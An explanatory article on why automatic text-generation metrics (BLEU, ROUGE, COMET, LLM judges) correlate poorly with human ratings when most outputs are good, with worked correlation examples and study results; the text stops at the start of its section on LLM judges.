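# Why automatic text-generation metrics agree poorly with human ratings when most outputs are good

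## How is an automatic metric checked against human ratings?

An automatic metric is a program that scores machine-generated text, such as a summary or a chatbot's reply. Researchers use metrics because having people rate every output is slow and expensive. A metric is only useful if its scores agree with the ratings people would have given, so researchers also test the metrics, a practice they call meta-evaluation. They usually collect human ratings for a set of outputs, run the metric on the same outputs and calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

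The correlation between a metric's scores and human ratings is often low when most of the outputs in the test are good. One cause is that some metrics misjudge good outputs. Another is that the ratings bunch near the top of the scale, which lowers the correlation even if the metric is no less accurate. To tell these causes apart, a reader needs to know how the correlation is calculated.

### The metrics and the ratings

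Most metrics belong to one of three families. Word-overlap metrics count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. The best known are BLEU, a 2002 metric from machine translation, and ROUGE, a 2004 metric for summaries. Roughly, BLEU measures how much of the output also occurs in the reference, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference also occurs in the output. Learned metrics, such as BLEURT and COMET, are models trained on existing human ratings to emulate them (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*). LLM judges are large language models that rate an output in response to a written prompt. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the field more finely and puts metrics like BERTScore in a separate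 category. BERTScore turns the words of the output and the reference into vectors, so that a synonym can count as a near match.

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical judge prompt. The prompt names the task and the criterion, includes the source text and the output, and instructs the judge to write a short analysis and then give a rating on a fixed scale.

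Collecting the human ratings takes more work. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) studied systems that turn database entries about restaurants and hotels into sentences. Crowd workers saw an entry with two systems' sentences side by side and rated each sentence from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality. Three workers rated every output, and no worker could rate more than 20. The researchers used the median of the three ratings so that one unusual rating would not skew the result. The raters still agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement.

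Other datasets collect ratings differently. SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries, averages three ratings per summary on a 1 to 5 scale, which allows only 13 possible values and so produces many ties. The WebNLG 2020 data use a scale from 0 to 100. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent papers that used human evaluation and found a median of three raters and 170 outputs. Yes-or-no judgements were the most common format, at 26% of papers, while pairwise comparisons, Likert scales (a few labelled steps, such as 1 to 5) and other numeric scales each appeared in 21% or 22%. None of the papers used a power analysis to calculate how many samples they needed. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), researchers have yet to agree on what counts as human judgement or how to collect it. Human ratings therefore contain errors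 too, and a low correlation with them doesn't necessarily mean the metric is bad.

### Three coefficients

Researchers use three correlation coefficients. To see how they differ, suppose people rate six outputs from 1 to 6, and a metric scores the same outputs from 0 to 1.

| Output | Human rating | Metric score | Metric's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 2 |
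| D | 4 | 0.50 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 0.90 | 6 |

Pearson's r measures how close the points come to a straight line. For each output, take the distance of the metric score $x_i$ from the average metric score and the distance of the human rating $z_i$ from the average human rating, and multiply the two. Add up the products, then divide by a term that removes the units:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(z_i-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (z_i-\bar{z})^2}}$$

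Here the products add up to 2.30, and the two sums of squares are 0.40 and 17.5, so $r = 2.30/\sqrt{7.0} = 0.87$.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of raw values. When there are no ties it reduces to a short formula, in which $d_i$ is the gap between an output's two ranks and $n$ is the number of outputs:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The metric swaps B with C and D with E relative to the human ranking, so four outputs are each off by one rank and $\rho = 1 - 24/210 = 0.89$. Lowering F's score from 0.90 to 0.60 would not change $\rho$, because F would still rank first. It would also space the six scores evenly, making $r$ exactly equal to $\rho$.

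Kendall's tau works on pairs. A pair of outputs is concordant if the metric and the people put the two in the same order, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six outputs make 15 pairs, of which 13 are concordant, so $\tau = 11/15 = 0.73$. (Papers on metrics generally use tau-b, a variant whose denominator allows for ties.) The same two swaps give a rho of 0.89. Tau is usually smaller than rho on the same data, so one paper's tau can't be meaningfully compared with another paper's rho.

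### Three levels

The coefficient is only half of the choice. A test set normally contains outputs from several systems, meaning several text-generating programs, each run on the same list of inputs. That allows at least three calculations:

- Output-level correlation pools every output from every system and computes one coefficient over the whole pile.
- System-level correlation first averages the metric scores and the human ratings for each system, and then correlates the averages. With ten systems there are ten points.
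- Per-input correlation takes one input at a time, correlates the scores of the different systems' outputs for that input, and averages the results over all inputs.

System-level correlation measures how well a metric ranks systems, and per-input correlation measures how well it ranks several summaries of the same article. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) formally define both in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. They acknowledge in a footnote that correlation coefficients cannot strictly be averaged, though this is common practice in summarisation.

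The same metric scores can look excellent or useless depending on the level at which they are compared with human ratings. In the table below, people give system P a 3, Q a 4 and R a 5 on each of three inputs.

| | Human rating | Metric, input 1 | Metric, input 2 | Metric, input 3 | Metric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| System Q | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
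| System R | 5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pearson's r with the human rating | | 0.92 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At system level, the metric correlates perfectly with human ratings (r = 1.00). The per-input correlation, averaged over the three inputs, is −0.03, and pooling all nine outputs gives 0.34. These figures differ only in how the scores are grouped. The metric makes large errors on single outputs, but averaging over inputs cancels them out.

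A metric's correlation with human ratings depends on how the outputs are grouped. In the averages that Gao and colleagues report over their rating datasets, BLEU's correlation with human ratings is 0.52 at system level and 0.21 over pooled outputs. When they take one system's outputs at a time, correlate across inputs and average over systems, BLEU's correlation is −0.01. So BLEU has some value for telling systems apart but, on these data, none for telling one system's better outputs from its worse ones. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to rate outputs from 1 to 5, does far better, but its correlations fall in the same order, from 0.92 to 0.51 to 0.31.

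A high system-level correlation also needs some caution because it is calculated from few systems, between 5 and 16 per dataset in that study, and a single very bad one can inflate it. Gao and colleagues split the inputs at random into two halves, ranked 32 metrics on each half and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau was 0.77 when they ranked the metrics by output-level Pearson correlation, but 0.49 with system-level Spearman correlation, so a good part of any ranking based on system-level Spearman correlation is due to chance.

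Metrics are not all validated against human ratings in the same way. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) tabulates how well-known metrics were first validated: BLEU with Pearson at system level, BERTScore with Pearson and Kendall at system and output level, and the LLM judge Prometheus with Pearson at output level only. All of these validations reported good correlations, but the numbers are not comparable because the coefficients and levels differ.

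### Order and level

All three coefficients measure whether higher scores go with higher ratings, but not whether the scores are right. The value of r doesn't change if a constant is added to every metric score or every score is multiplied by the same positive number, and rho and tau don't change as long as the scores stay in the same order.

When the human ratings for the six toy outputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the metric's scores differ from them by 0.17 on average. Halving every metric score raises the average difference to 0.32 but leaves r, rho and tau at 0.87, 0.89 and 0.73. Actual judges can show a similar pattern. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo's scores average 0.47 on a common 0 to 1 scale, well below the human average of 0.65, although the system-level correlation is 0.92.

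Whether a metric needs to match the level of human ratings or only their order depends on its use. A researcher choosing between two summarisation systems needs only the order. A newspaper that publishes any machine summary scoring above 0.7 also needs the level, because a metric that scores too low will block good summaries however well it ranks them. A metric can match one without the other. It can underrate every good output by the same amount and still correlate perfectly with human ratings. Conversely, if people rate all the outputs between 4.5 and 5 and the metric scores them all near 4.7, its scores are nearly right but its correlation may still be close to zero.

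Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, used GPT-4.1-mini to rate passages that language models had written to fill gaps in stories, and had two people rate 300 of the passages on the same 1 to 5 scales. The judge's Spearman correlation averaged 0.60 with one person and 0.56 with the other. The two people's agreement with each other was 0.65, and the paper treats the small gap as evidence that the judge is reliable. But the 0.65 is a Cohen's kappa, which measures whether two raters give the same rating, corrected for chance, while Spearman correlation measures whether they rank the passages in a similar order. A judge that rated every passage a full point too low would keep its Spearman correlation but lose most of its kappa. So the comparison doesn't show whether the judge's ratings are at the right level.

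### How often researchers check

Hossain and colleagues checked for agreement with human ratings, but many papers don't. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) reviewed 102 papers from two 2023 conferences. Of these, 98 used automatic metrics, 59 used human evaluation and 53 used both, but few of the 53 checked whether the two agreed. The papers gave no reason for choosing a metric in 77% of 634 uses, and justified the choice by a correlation with human judgement in only five. BLEU and ROUGE were still the most common choices.

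LLM judges have become common, but most papers that use one still don't compare it with human ratings. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. LLM judges went from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared a judge with human ratings, about a third of those that used one. When nine researchers read 90 of the papers themselves, they agreed with the machine extraction 89% of the time on whether a paper made this comparison.

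Cost partly explains why many papers don't compare their LLM judge with human ratings, since 246 of the 679 papers with an LLM judge collected no human ratings. Cost can't explain why another 179 collected ratings but never made the comparison. In about three quarters of those 179, the people and the judge had rated at least one criterion in common.

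## What happened when metrics were tested on mostly good outputs?

Papers that introduce a new metric still cite the restaurant and hotel study by Novikova and colleagues as evidence that older metrics agree poorly with people. The researchers suggested that agreement was poor because most of the outputs in the study were good. The low correlations are well supported, but this explanation is a conjecture, and the study's own tables contain evidence both for and against it.

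### The test

The study's 2,460 outputs came from three systems trained on examples to turn a short list of facts about a restaurant or hotel into a sentence. RNNLG is a recurrent neural network. TGEN plans the sentence's grammatical structure as a tree, and a rule-based module then produces the wording. LOLS learns by imitation, with BLEU and ROUGE as part of its training signal. The inputs came from the datasets BAGEL (restaurants in Cambridge), SFREST (restaurants in San Francisco) and SFHOTEL (hotels in San Francisco). Each dataset has outputs from only two of the systems.

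Eleven of the 21 metrics are word-based. Ten of these compare the output with references, and one, SIM, estimates how close the output's meaning is to the input's. The other ten metrics don't need references. They include sentence length, syllable counts, a reading-ease formula, the number of misspellings and the score from a grammar parser.

Crowd workers judged whether each output gave all the useful information in the input (informativeness), whether a native speaker could have produced it (naturalness), and how grammatical and fluent it was (quality). Their agreement was 0.45 overall, 0.50 on SFHOTEL, 0.35 on SFREST and 0.31 on BAGEL.

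### Single outputs and whole systems

Novikova and colleagues computed Spearman's rho over single outputs, separately for each system on each dataset. The table shows the strongest correlation that any word-based metric reached, ignoring its sign. It also shows the standard deviation (SD) of the human ratings, a measure of their spread.

| System and dataset | Outputs | Informativeness: SD | Best rho | Naturalness: SD | Best rho | Quality: SD | Best rho |
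|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGEN, BAGEL | 202 | 1.09 | 0.30 | 1.26 | 0.19 | 1.19 | 0.16 |
| LOLS, BAGEL | 202 | 1.23 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.19 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| RNNLG, SFHOTEL | 477 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.13 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.10 |
| LOLS, SFHOTEL | 398 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 1.26 | 0.12 |
| RNNLG, SFREST | 600 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.17 | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| LOLS, SFREST | 581 | 1.07 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0.19 | 1.33 | 0.18 |

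All of these correlations are weak. The strongest for any of the 21 metrics was 0.33, between the number of words per sentence and informativeness for TGEN on BAGEL, probably just because longer sentences have room for more facts. On the other datasets, the same metric never got above 0.18. As a check, the researchers gave the outputs random scores, which reached 0.09 at best. The best word-based metrics on RNNLG's hotel sentences did about as well, at 0.09 and 0.10.

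In a coarser test, a metric only had to predict which of two systems' sentences for the same input people rated higher, or that people rated them the same. Random scores were right 25% to 44% of the time and the metrics 31% to 50%, depending on the dataset and the question raters answered. On BAGEL, the word-based metrics beat the random score on all three questions, but on the other datasets most of them did not.

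The results for whole systems look better. On all three datasets, BLEU-1, which counts single shared words, gave the higher average score to the system that people found more informative. The researchers concluded that metrics "perform reliably at system-level", but the evidence for this is weak. Each dataset had only two systems, so there are only three comparisons for each question, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. BLEU-1 also picked the more natural system on only two of the three datasets, and the higher-quality system on only one. A later study of the same data, *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text* (Zhu and Bhat, 2020), left out system-level correlations because there were too few systems for them to be meaningful.

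### Bad outputs against the rest

To find out why the output-level correlations were so low, Novikova and colleagues grouped the outputs by median rating into bad (1 or 2), good (5 or 6) and average (the rest). They recomputed the correlations within the bad group, and within the average and good groups combined. The ranges below cover the eleven word-based metrics.

| | Bad outputs (1–2) | Average and good outputs (3–6) |
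|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Naturalness | 0.21 to 0.31 | −0.03 to 0.15 |
| Quality | 0.01 to 0.21 | −0.08 to 0.08 |

On informativeness, the metrics could somewhat distinguish very bad sentences from merely bad ones, but could barely distinguish a sentence rated 3 from one rated 6.

The test set contained few bad sentences. People rated 79% of the outputs good for informativeness, 64% for naturalness and 58% for quality, and they gave low ratings to at most 7% on any of these criteria. Novikova and colleagues inferred that this mix could explain the low overall correlations, because the metrics work on bad outputs, which were rare, but fail on the better ones, which made up most of the data. They wrote that it would also explain why the metrics did worst on RNNLG, a system that produced very few bad sentences.

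### How well the explanation holds up

The metrics agreed with human ratings better on bad outputs than on the rest for informativeness and naturalness, but not for quality. The paper's text describes the same pattern for all three questions, but its detailed figures show that ten of the eleven metrics correlated with quality at 0.08 or less among the bad outputs, no better than among the others. Quality also had the smallest share of good ratings. If the share of good outputs were the main cause of the low correlations, the metrics should have done best on quality, but they generally did worst. A likely reason is that overlap with a reference partly reflects whether the facts are present but reflects little about grammar.

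The bad group is also small. Seven per cent of 2,460 is about 170 outputs, and for informativeness the number must be lower still. Among the bad outputs, the metric NIST correlated at 0.26 with informativeness, which was not marked as statistically significant. It would have been significant in any sample of more than about 60 outputs, so the group was probably no larger than that. With 60 outputs, a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. The metrics therefore probably do track informativeness better at the bottom of the scale, but how much better is uncertain.

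The groups also cover different ranges of ratings. The bad group contains only two rating values, so a correlation within it measures only whether the 2s score higher than the 1s, while the combined group contains four. A narrower range tends to lower a correlation, yet the bad group's correlations were higher. This suggests that the metrics really are worse at judging better sentences. But Novikova and colleagues reported no correlation for the good group alone, so how well the metrics do among the 5s and 6s is unknown.

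The explanation could also mean that the metrics are no worse on good outputs and that the bunched ratings alone lower the correlation. The first table gives this reading some support, because RNNLG's two rows have the narrowest spread of ratings and the weakest correlations on all three questions. But both rows come from the same system, and RNNLG may write sentences that these metrics score less accurately, for instance by wording things differently from the references.

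The researchers could have distinguished between the two readings by recomputing the correlations on equal numbers of bad, average and good outputs. They didn't, and the small number of bad outputs would have made the result imprecise. They wrote only that the mix of outputs "could explain" the low correlations.

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain why the metrics did better on some datasets than others. The metrics did best on BAGEL, where the raters agreed least (just 0.16 on informativeness), and poorly on SFHOTEL, where the raters agreed most.

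### Other suspects

Novikova and colleagues named several other possible causes, including the number of references. BAGEL has two per input, while the San Francisco datasets have 5.35 on average, and Novikova and colleagues suggested that with more references almost any sentence will match one of them. The average scores don't fit this well, since BLEU-1 averaged between 0.75 and 0.81 on BAGEL and between 0.59 and 0.85 on the two San Francisco datasets. Zhu and Bhat found the opposite effect in sentence simplification, where metrics that use references agreed better with people's grammar ratings as the number of references grew.

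The quality of the references is a more convincing explanation. Crowd workers wrote them, and some contain mistakes, such as "Fifth Floor does not allow childs". If a system learns to copy such a mistake, its output overlaps more with the references, but people rate it lower.

They also suspected that the type of sentence affected how well the metrics agreed with people. BAGEL contains only sentences that give information, while the San Francisco datasets also include confirmations and goodbyes. They wrote that agreement was better on the informative sentences, but their figures support this only for some metrics. The correlation between sentence length in words and naturalness was stronger on informative sentences (−0.19) than on the others (−0.03). The correlation for BLEU-1 was weaker on informative sentences (0.14) than on the others (0.20), and the same was true of ROUGE and METEOR.

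The last possible explanation was the mismatch between scales. People might give two sentences the same rating of 6, while BLEU gives one 0.98 and the other 1.0. The researchers changed something and reran the test only for this explanation. Rounding the metric scores to the rating scale improved agreement with human ratings on SFREST, but only for informativeness.

### Later tests

Newer metrics did somewhat better on the same ratings. *MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) tested metrics that compare the output and the reference as sets of word vectors. On BAGEL and SFHOTEL, the best of these reached a correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.23 for BLEU-1.

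Zhu and Bhat tested GRUEN, a metric that scores a text for grammar, repetition and coherence without using a reference, on all 2,460 outputs. They kept the original mix of ratings, so every metric was tested on the same skewed data. The overlap and word-vector metrics had correlations with human ratings between −0.15 and 0.11. GRUEN reached 0.44 on SFHOTEL for both naturalness and quality, and between 0.19 and 0.27 on the other two datasets. The researchers had tuned GRUEN's settings to maximise its correlation with held-out human ratings, which may have helped. Even so, 0.44 is too far from zero for the skew alone to explain the other metrics' results. Zhu and Bhat attribute those results to the older metrics' failure to give high scores to good outputs.

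Their figures for the older metrics don't match the 2017 ones. BLEU-1's correlation with naturalness on SFHOTEL is 0.18 in the 2017 study and 0.03 in theirs. They attribute such differences to presentation, since the 2017 paper mainly reports the best result for each system. But the 0.18 is for the whole dataset, which that paper also covers. Differences in the scoring code are a possible cause. Researchers who later tried to reproduce MoverScore's results on BAGEL and SFHOTEL wrote their own evaluation scripts, according to *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022).

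LLM judges haven't solved the problem on this kind of text. *OpeNLGauge* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) averages ratings from five open-weight language models, each of which marks the errors in a text and rates it. On the San Francisco restaurant and hotel sentences, this judge, other LLM judges and trained metrics mostly correlated with human ratings at 0.2 to 0.4, and the highest correlation was 0.415. On the factual consistency of news summaries, the same judge reached 0.75. Kartáč and colleagues credit the restaurant and hotel data to the 2015 paper that introduced RNNLG, so these ratings may not be the ones from 2017. The models they used date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

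Correlations were also weak for newer generators. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) lists poor correlations for BLEU, ROUGE and three similar metrics on the E2E dataset, a later collection of restaurant descriptions. *XQDT* (2026) introduces a metric that checks a sentence against its input data, and tests it on the WebNLG 2020 ratings. The metric's scores correlated strongly with human ratings at system level. For single texts, it scored higher than competing metrics on precision and recall, but only marginally higher on the measure that combines the two.

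Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis*, used a test that doesn't depend on how many outputs are good. They split summaries and dialogue replies into those rated below 3, at 3 and above 3, and measured how far apart a metric's scores were for each pair of groups. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 when the two groups' scores are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap. The best result on one set of summaries was 0.58, from UniEval, a metric that answers yes-or-no questions about a text. BERTScore reached 0.56. UniEval's correlation with human ratings over the summarisation data was only 0.34, so a metric can separate levels of quality fairly well and still have an unimpressive correlation.

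Translation research comes closest to repeating the 2017 split by quality, with far better generators. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024), every metric correlated less well with human scores on high-quality translations than on the full set. The paper tentatively attributes this to the narrow range of scores and the many ties among good translations. But nine of the 15 metrics also failed to give valid scores to translations in which people had found no errors, which a narrow range of human scores can't explain. However, the 2020 survey describes a translation study in which Fomicheva and Specia found that metrics were better at distinguishing among good translations than among bad ones.

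## Why do metrics give low scores to outputs that people rate highly?

When a metric gives a perfect translation a low score, the problem is in how the metric produces its score, and the causes differ between word-overlap metrics, trained metrics and LLM judges. Lowering every good output's score by the same amount doesn't change the metric's correlation with human ratings, but lowering only some of those scores, for reasons unrelated to quality, reduces it.

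### Word overlap: one reference, many good sentences

Novikova and colleagues give an example from their hotel data in which the input contained only the hotel's name and the fact that it has internet. The LOLS system generated "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", and the closest reference was "the donatello has internet". Raters gave the LOLS sentence 6 out of 6.

BLEU-4 is built from four fractions, the shares of the output's single words, word pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The output has 11 words, and three of them ("internet", "the" and "donatello") are in the reference. Of its 10 word pairs, only "the donatello" is. None of its nine triples or eight four-word sequences match. BLEU-4 multiplies the fractions and takes the fourth root:

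$$\text{BLEU-4} = \left(\frac{3}{11}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{0}{9}\cdot\frac{0}{8}\right)^{1/4} = 0$$

If any fraction is zero, the whole BLEU score is zero, so many implementations smooth the counts. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction except the first raises the score to 0.15. BLEU-1, which uses only the first fraction, gives 0.27. ROUGE gives a higher score for single words, since three of the reference's four words appear in the output, but only one of the reference's three word pairs does.

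Novikova and colleagues rescaled the overlap metrics to the raters' 1 to 6 range, and all of them scored below 1.5. The exact figure depends on the rescaling. Stretching BLEU-1 linearly from 0–1 to 1–6 would give 2.4, which is still in the bottom half of the scale for a sentence that raters gave the top rating.

In another of their examples, the overlap metrics rank two sentences in the wrong order. The system TGEN wrote a sentence that begins "x is a restaurant on the riverside called located at", where "x" stands for the restaurant's name, and stays garbled to the end. Raters gave it a 1. But it shares 7 of its 15 words with its reference, along with three word pairs and one triple, and its overlap metrics averaged 2.4 after rescaling, compared with 1.4 for the hotel sentence.

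A few invented sentences show how easily this happens. The reference is again "the donatello has internet".

| Output | Correct? | Words shared | Word pairs shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| the donatello has internet | yes | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| the donatello offers internet access | yes | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| there is internet at the donatello | yes | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| you can get online at the donatello | yes | 2 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
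| the donatello has no internet | no | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| the donatello has parking | no | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

Both wrong sentences score higher than all three correct paraphrases. A system that copies the usual sentence pattern but sometimes gets the fact wrong can therefore score higher than one that always states the fact correctly but in different words.

The problem grows as systems improve. Some poor outputs omit facts or are incoherent, and these faults usually reduce the number of words they share with the references, so overlap partly reflects quality. Once nearly every output has the right facts and good grammar, most of the remaining differences in overlap come from choices of wording that people don't mark down. Longer texts make the problem worse. If each sentence of a five-sentence summary has ten acceptable wordings, the summary has 100,000 acceptable versions, and a handful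 of references covers almost none of them.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, a 2026 study of machine translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, found that some translations with near-perfect human scores had a BLEU below 0.20 because their wording differed from the reference. It adds that one of the texts had only a single reference, which may have made BLEU look worse.

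Word-overlap metrics do much better when few wordings are acceptable. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* includes a test on chat messages, in which experts found no errors in more than 60% of the translations. BLEU gave near-perfect scores to 42% of the error-free translations into English and 38% of those out of English. Of the translations that received these scores, 93% of those into English and 88% of those out of English were error-free. BLEU did not have this success on longer text, probably because chat messages are short and formulaic enough that a good translation often matches the reference word for word.

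### Trained metrics: why scores shrink towards the average

When researchers train a metric on human ratings, they often penalise it by the square of each error, which favours cautious predictions. Suppose people give a certain kind of text a 6 half the time and a 4 the other half. Predicting 5 always gives a penalty of 1. Predicting 6 gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. So training pushes the metric towards 5, even for the texts that people gave a 6.

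A linear model shows how strong the effect is. Let $x$ be whatever the metric measures about a text, with mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. Let $y$ be the human rating, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_y$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two. The straight line with the smallest squared error gives each text the score

$$s = m + r\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}\,(x-\mu_x)$$

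Now take all the outputs that people gave the same rating $y$. If the relation is linear in this direction too, their average value of $x$ is

$$\mu_x + r\,\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_y}\,(y-m)$$

Putting this into the first formula, the standard deviations cancel, and the average score for outputs with rating $y$ is

$$m + r^2\,(y-m)$$

Because the correlation is applied twice, a metric with $r = 0.5$ keeps only a quarter of the distance between an output's rating and the average. The effect on good and bad outputs depends on the average rating. The table compares skewed ratings with a mean of 5 and balanced ratings with a mean of 3.5, both on a 1 to 6 scale with $r = 0.5$.

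| Human rating | Average score, mean rating 5 | Average score, mean rating 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.88 |
| 6 | 5.25 | 4.13 |

When trained on mostly good outputs, the metric scores the best ones 0.75 too low and the rare worst ones 3 too high. Someone who used it to block outputs scoring below 3 would let through a typical output that people rated 1.

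The result is different if the training ratings come from weaker systems than the ones being tested. A metric trained on the balanced ratings in the right-hand column still gives about 4.13 to outputs that deserve a 6, no matter how many of them a newer system produces. This may well affect translation metrics. COMET's training data contain ratings of translations from 2017 to 2020, BLEURT's go back to 2015, and researchers use both to score much better systems.

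Shrinkage doesn't lower the correlation by itself. Multiplying every score's distance from the average by four would undo the shrinkage and leave $r$ at 0.5. The metric agrees only moderately with people because $x$ is only moderately informative, which also causes the scores to bunch together.

Real metrics aren't linear, but several studies find the bunching that the formula predicts. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), the average scores of nine translation systems covered only 4% to 8% of the scale for trained metrics that use a reference and 3% to 6% for metrics that don't. Overlap metrics spread the systems about as widely as people did. With gaps as small as those from the trained metrics, a slight change in scores can reorder the systems.

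Metrics also miss some bad outputs. The Galen study found that COMET's scores concealed catastrophic failures on the passages with the hardest terminology. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) plotted COMET against expert scores and found a noisy, curved relation, with extreme outliers among the translations that experts gave the worst possible score. Neither study shows that squared-error training is the cause. A metric that can't detect a mistranslated medical term would miss it under any training method. The question of whether squared-error training is the cause also arises for ADEM, a trained metric for dialogue, where the mix of high and low ratings is different.

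### Translations without errors

*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* most directly tests how metrics treat good outputs. Experts had marked the errors in each translation. A translation without errors scores 0, and each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5. The share of error-free translations ranged from 19% for Chinese to English in 2023 to 63% for chat messages into English, and was 51% for both Hebrew to English in 2023 and English to German in 2022. In every dataset, more than half of the translations had no major errors, and the paper counts these as high-quality.

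The table shows pooled and per-input Spearman correlations with the expert scores for the 2023 English to German data.

| Metric | Pooled, all | Pooled, high-quality | Per input, all | Per input, high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
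| GEMBA-MQM | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

MetricX-23 and xCOMET are newer trained metrics, and GEMBA-MQM is a GPT-4 judge that marks errors. Every metric's pooled correlation is a third to a half lower on the high-quality translations than on the full set. Random samples of the same size from the full set gave nearly the same correlations as the full set, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the drop. On the 2022 English to German data, however, the two versions of MaTESe, a metric trained to mark error spans, had almost the same per-input correlation on high-quality translations as on all of them.

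The narrower range of quality may account for these drops. The paper's test on error-free translations avoids that problem because it doesn't use correlation. The researchers rescaled every metric to have a maximum of 1 and counted a score of 0.99 or more as correct. Nine metrics failed, including BLEURT, COMET and COMET's relatives. BLEU and chrF, which compares sequences of characters, gave the lowest scores.

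The paper attributes the trained metrics' low scores to their training ratings, which came from people scoring translations from 0 to 100 and agree poorly with experts' error counts. This is probably part of the reason, but the 2023 versions of CometKiwi, a metric that doesn't use a reference, had expert error scores in their training data and still never reached the maximum score. Squared-error training is another reason, because the best prediction equals the maximum only if every text that looks the same to the metric got the maximum, which almost never happens with noisy ratings.

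The six metrics that reached 0.99 made different mistakes. Precision is the share of a metric's near-perfect scores that went to error-free translations. Recall is the share of error-free translations that got a near-perfect score. The last row shows the result of calling every translation perfect.

| Precision / recall, % | English to German | Hebrew to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
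| MetricX-23 | 70 / 33 | 80 / 16 | 52 / 11 |
| MetricX-23-QE (no reference) | 66 / 14 | 70 / 64 | 55 / 20 |
| xCOMET-XL | 72 / 40 | 78 / 17 | 47 / 28 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 58 / 59 | 74 / 54 | 36 / 63 |
| MaTESe | 49 / 69 | 66 / 65 | 29 / 75 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 52 / 70 | 71 / 65 | 37 / 77 |
| Call everything perfect | 25 / 100 | 51 / 100 | 19 / 100 |

MetricX-23 gave near-perfect scores to only 11% to 33% of the error-free translations. GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe gave them to most of the error-free translations, but on Chinese to English about two thirds of their near-perfect scores went to translations with errors. GEMBA-MQM gave especially generous scores to translations by GPT-4, the model it runs on. MaTESe's 94% recall on the 2022 English to Russian data overstates how well it identified error-free translations, because only 48% of its near-perfect scores went to them and they made up 43% of the data.

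GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe mark errors, so they give the top score whenever they find none. That helps explain their high recall. MetricX-23 and xCOMET-XL predict a score for the whole sentence and give the top score less often.

The 0.99 threshold is a strict test of the absolute value of a metric's scores. A metric that gave every error-free translation 0.85 and every other translation less would fail it completely, although it would separate perfect from imperfect translations without a mistake. So the test shows that most of these metrics' scores can't be taken at face value, but not how well the nine failing metrics would do with a lower threshold.

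### LLM judges: lenient, harsh or squeezed into the middle

Studies of LLM judges seem to contradict each other, with some finding the judges too generous and others too strict.

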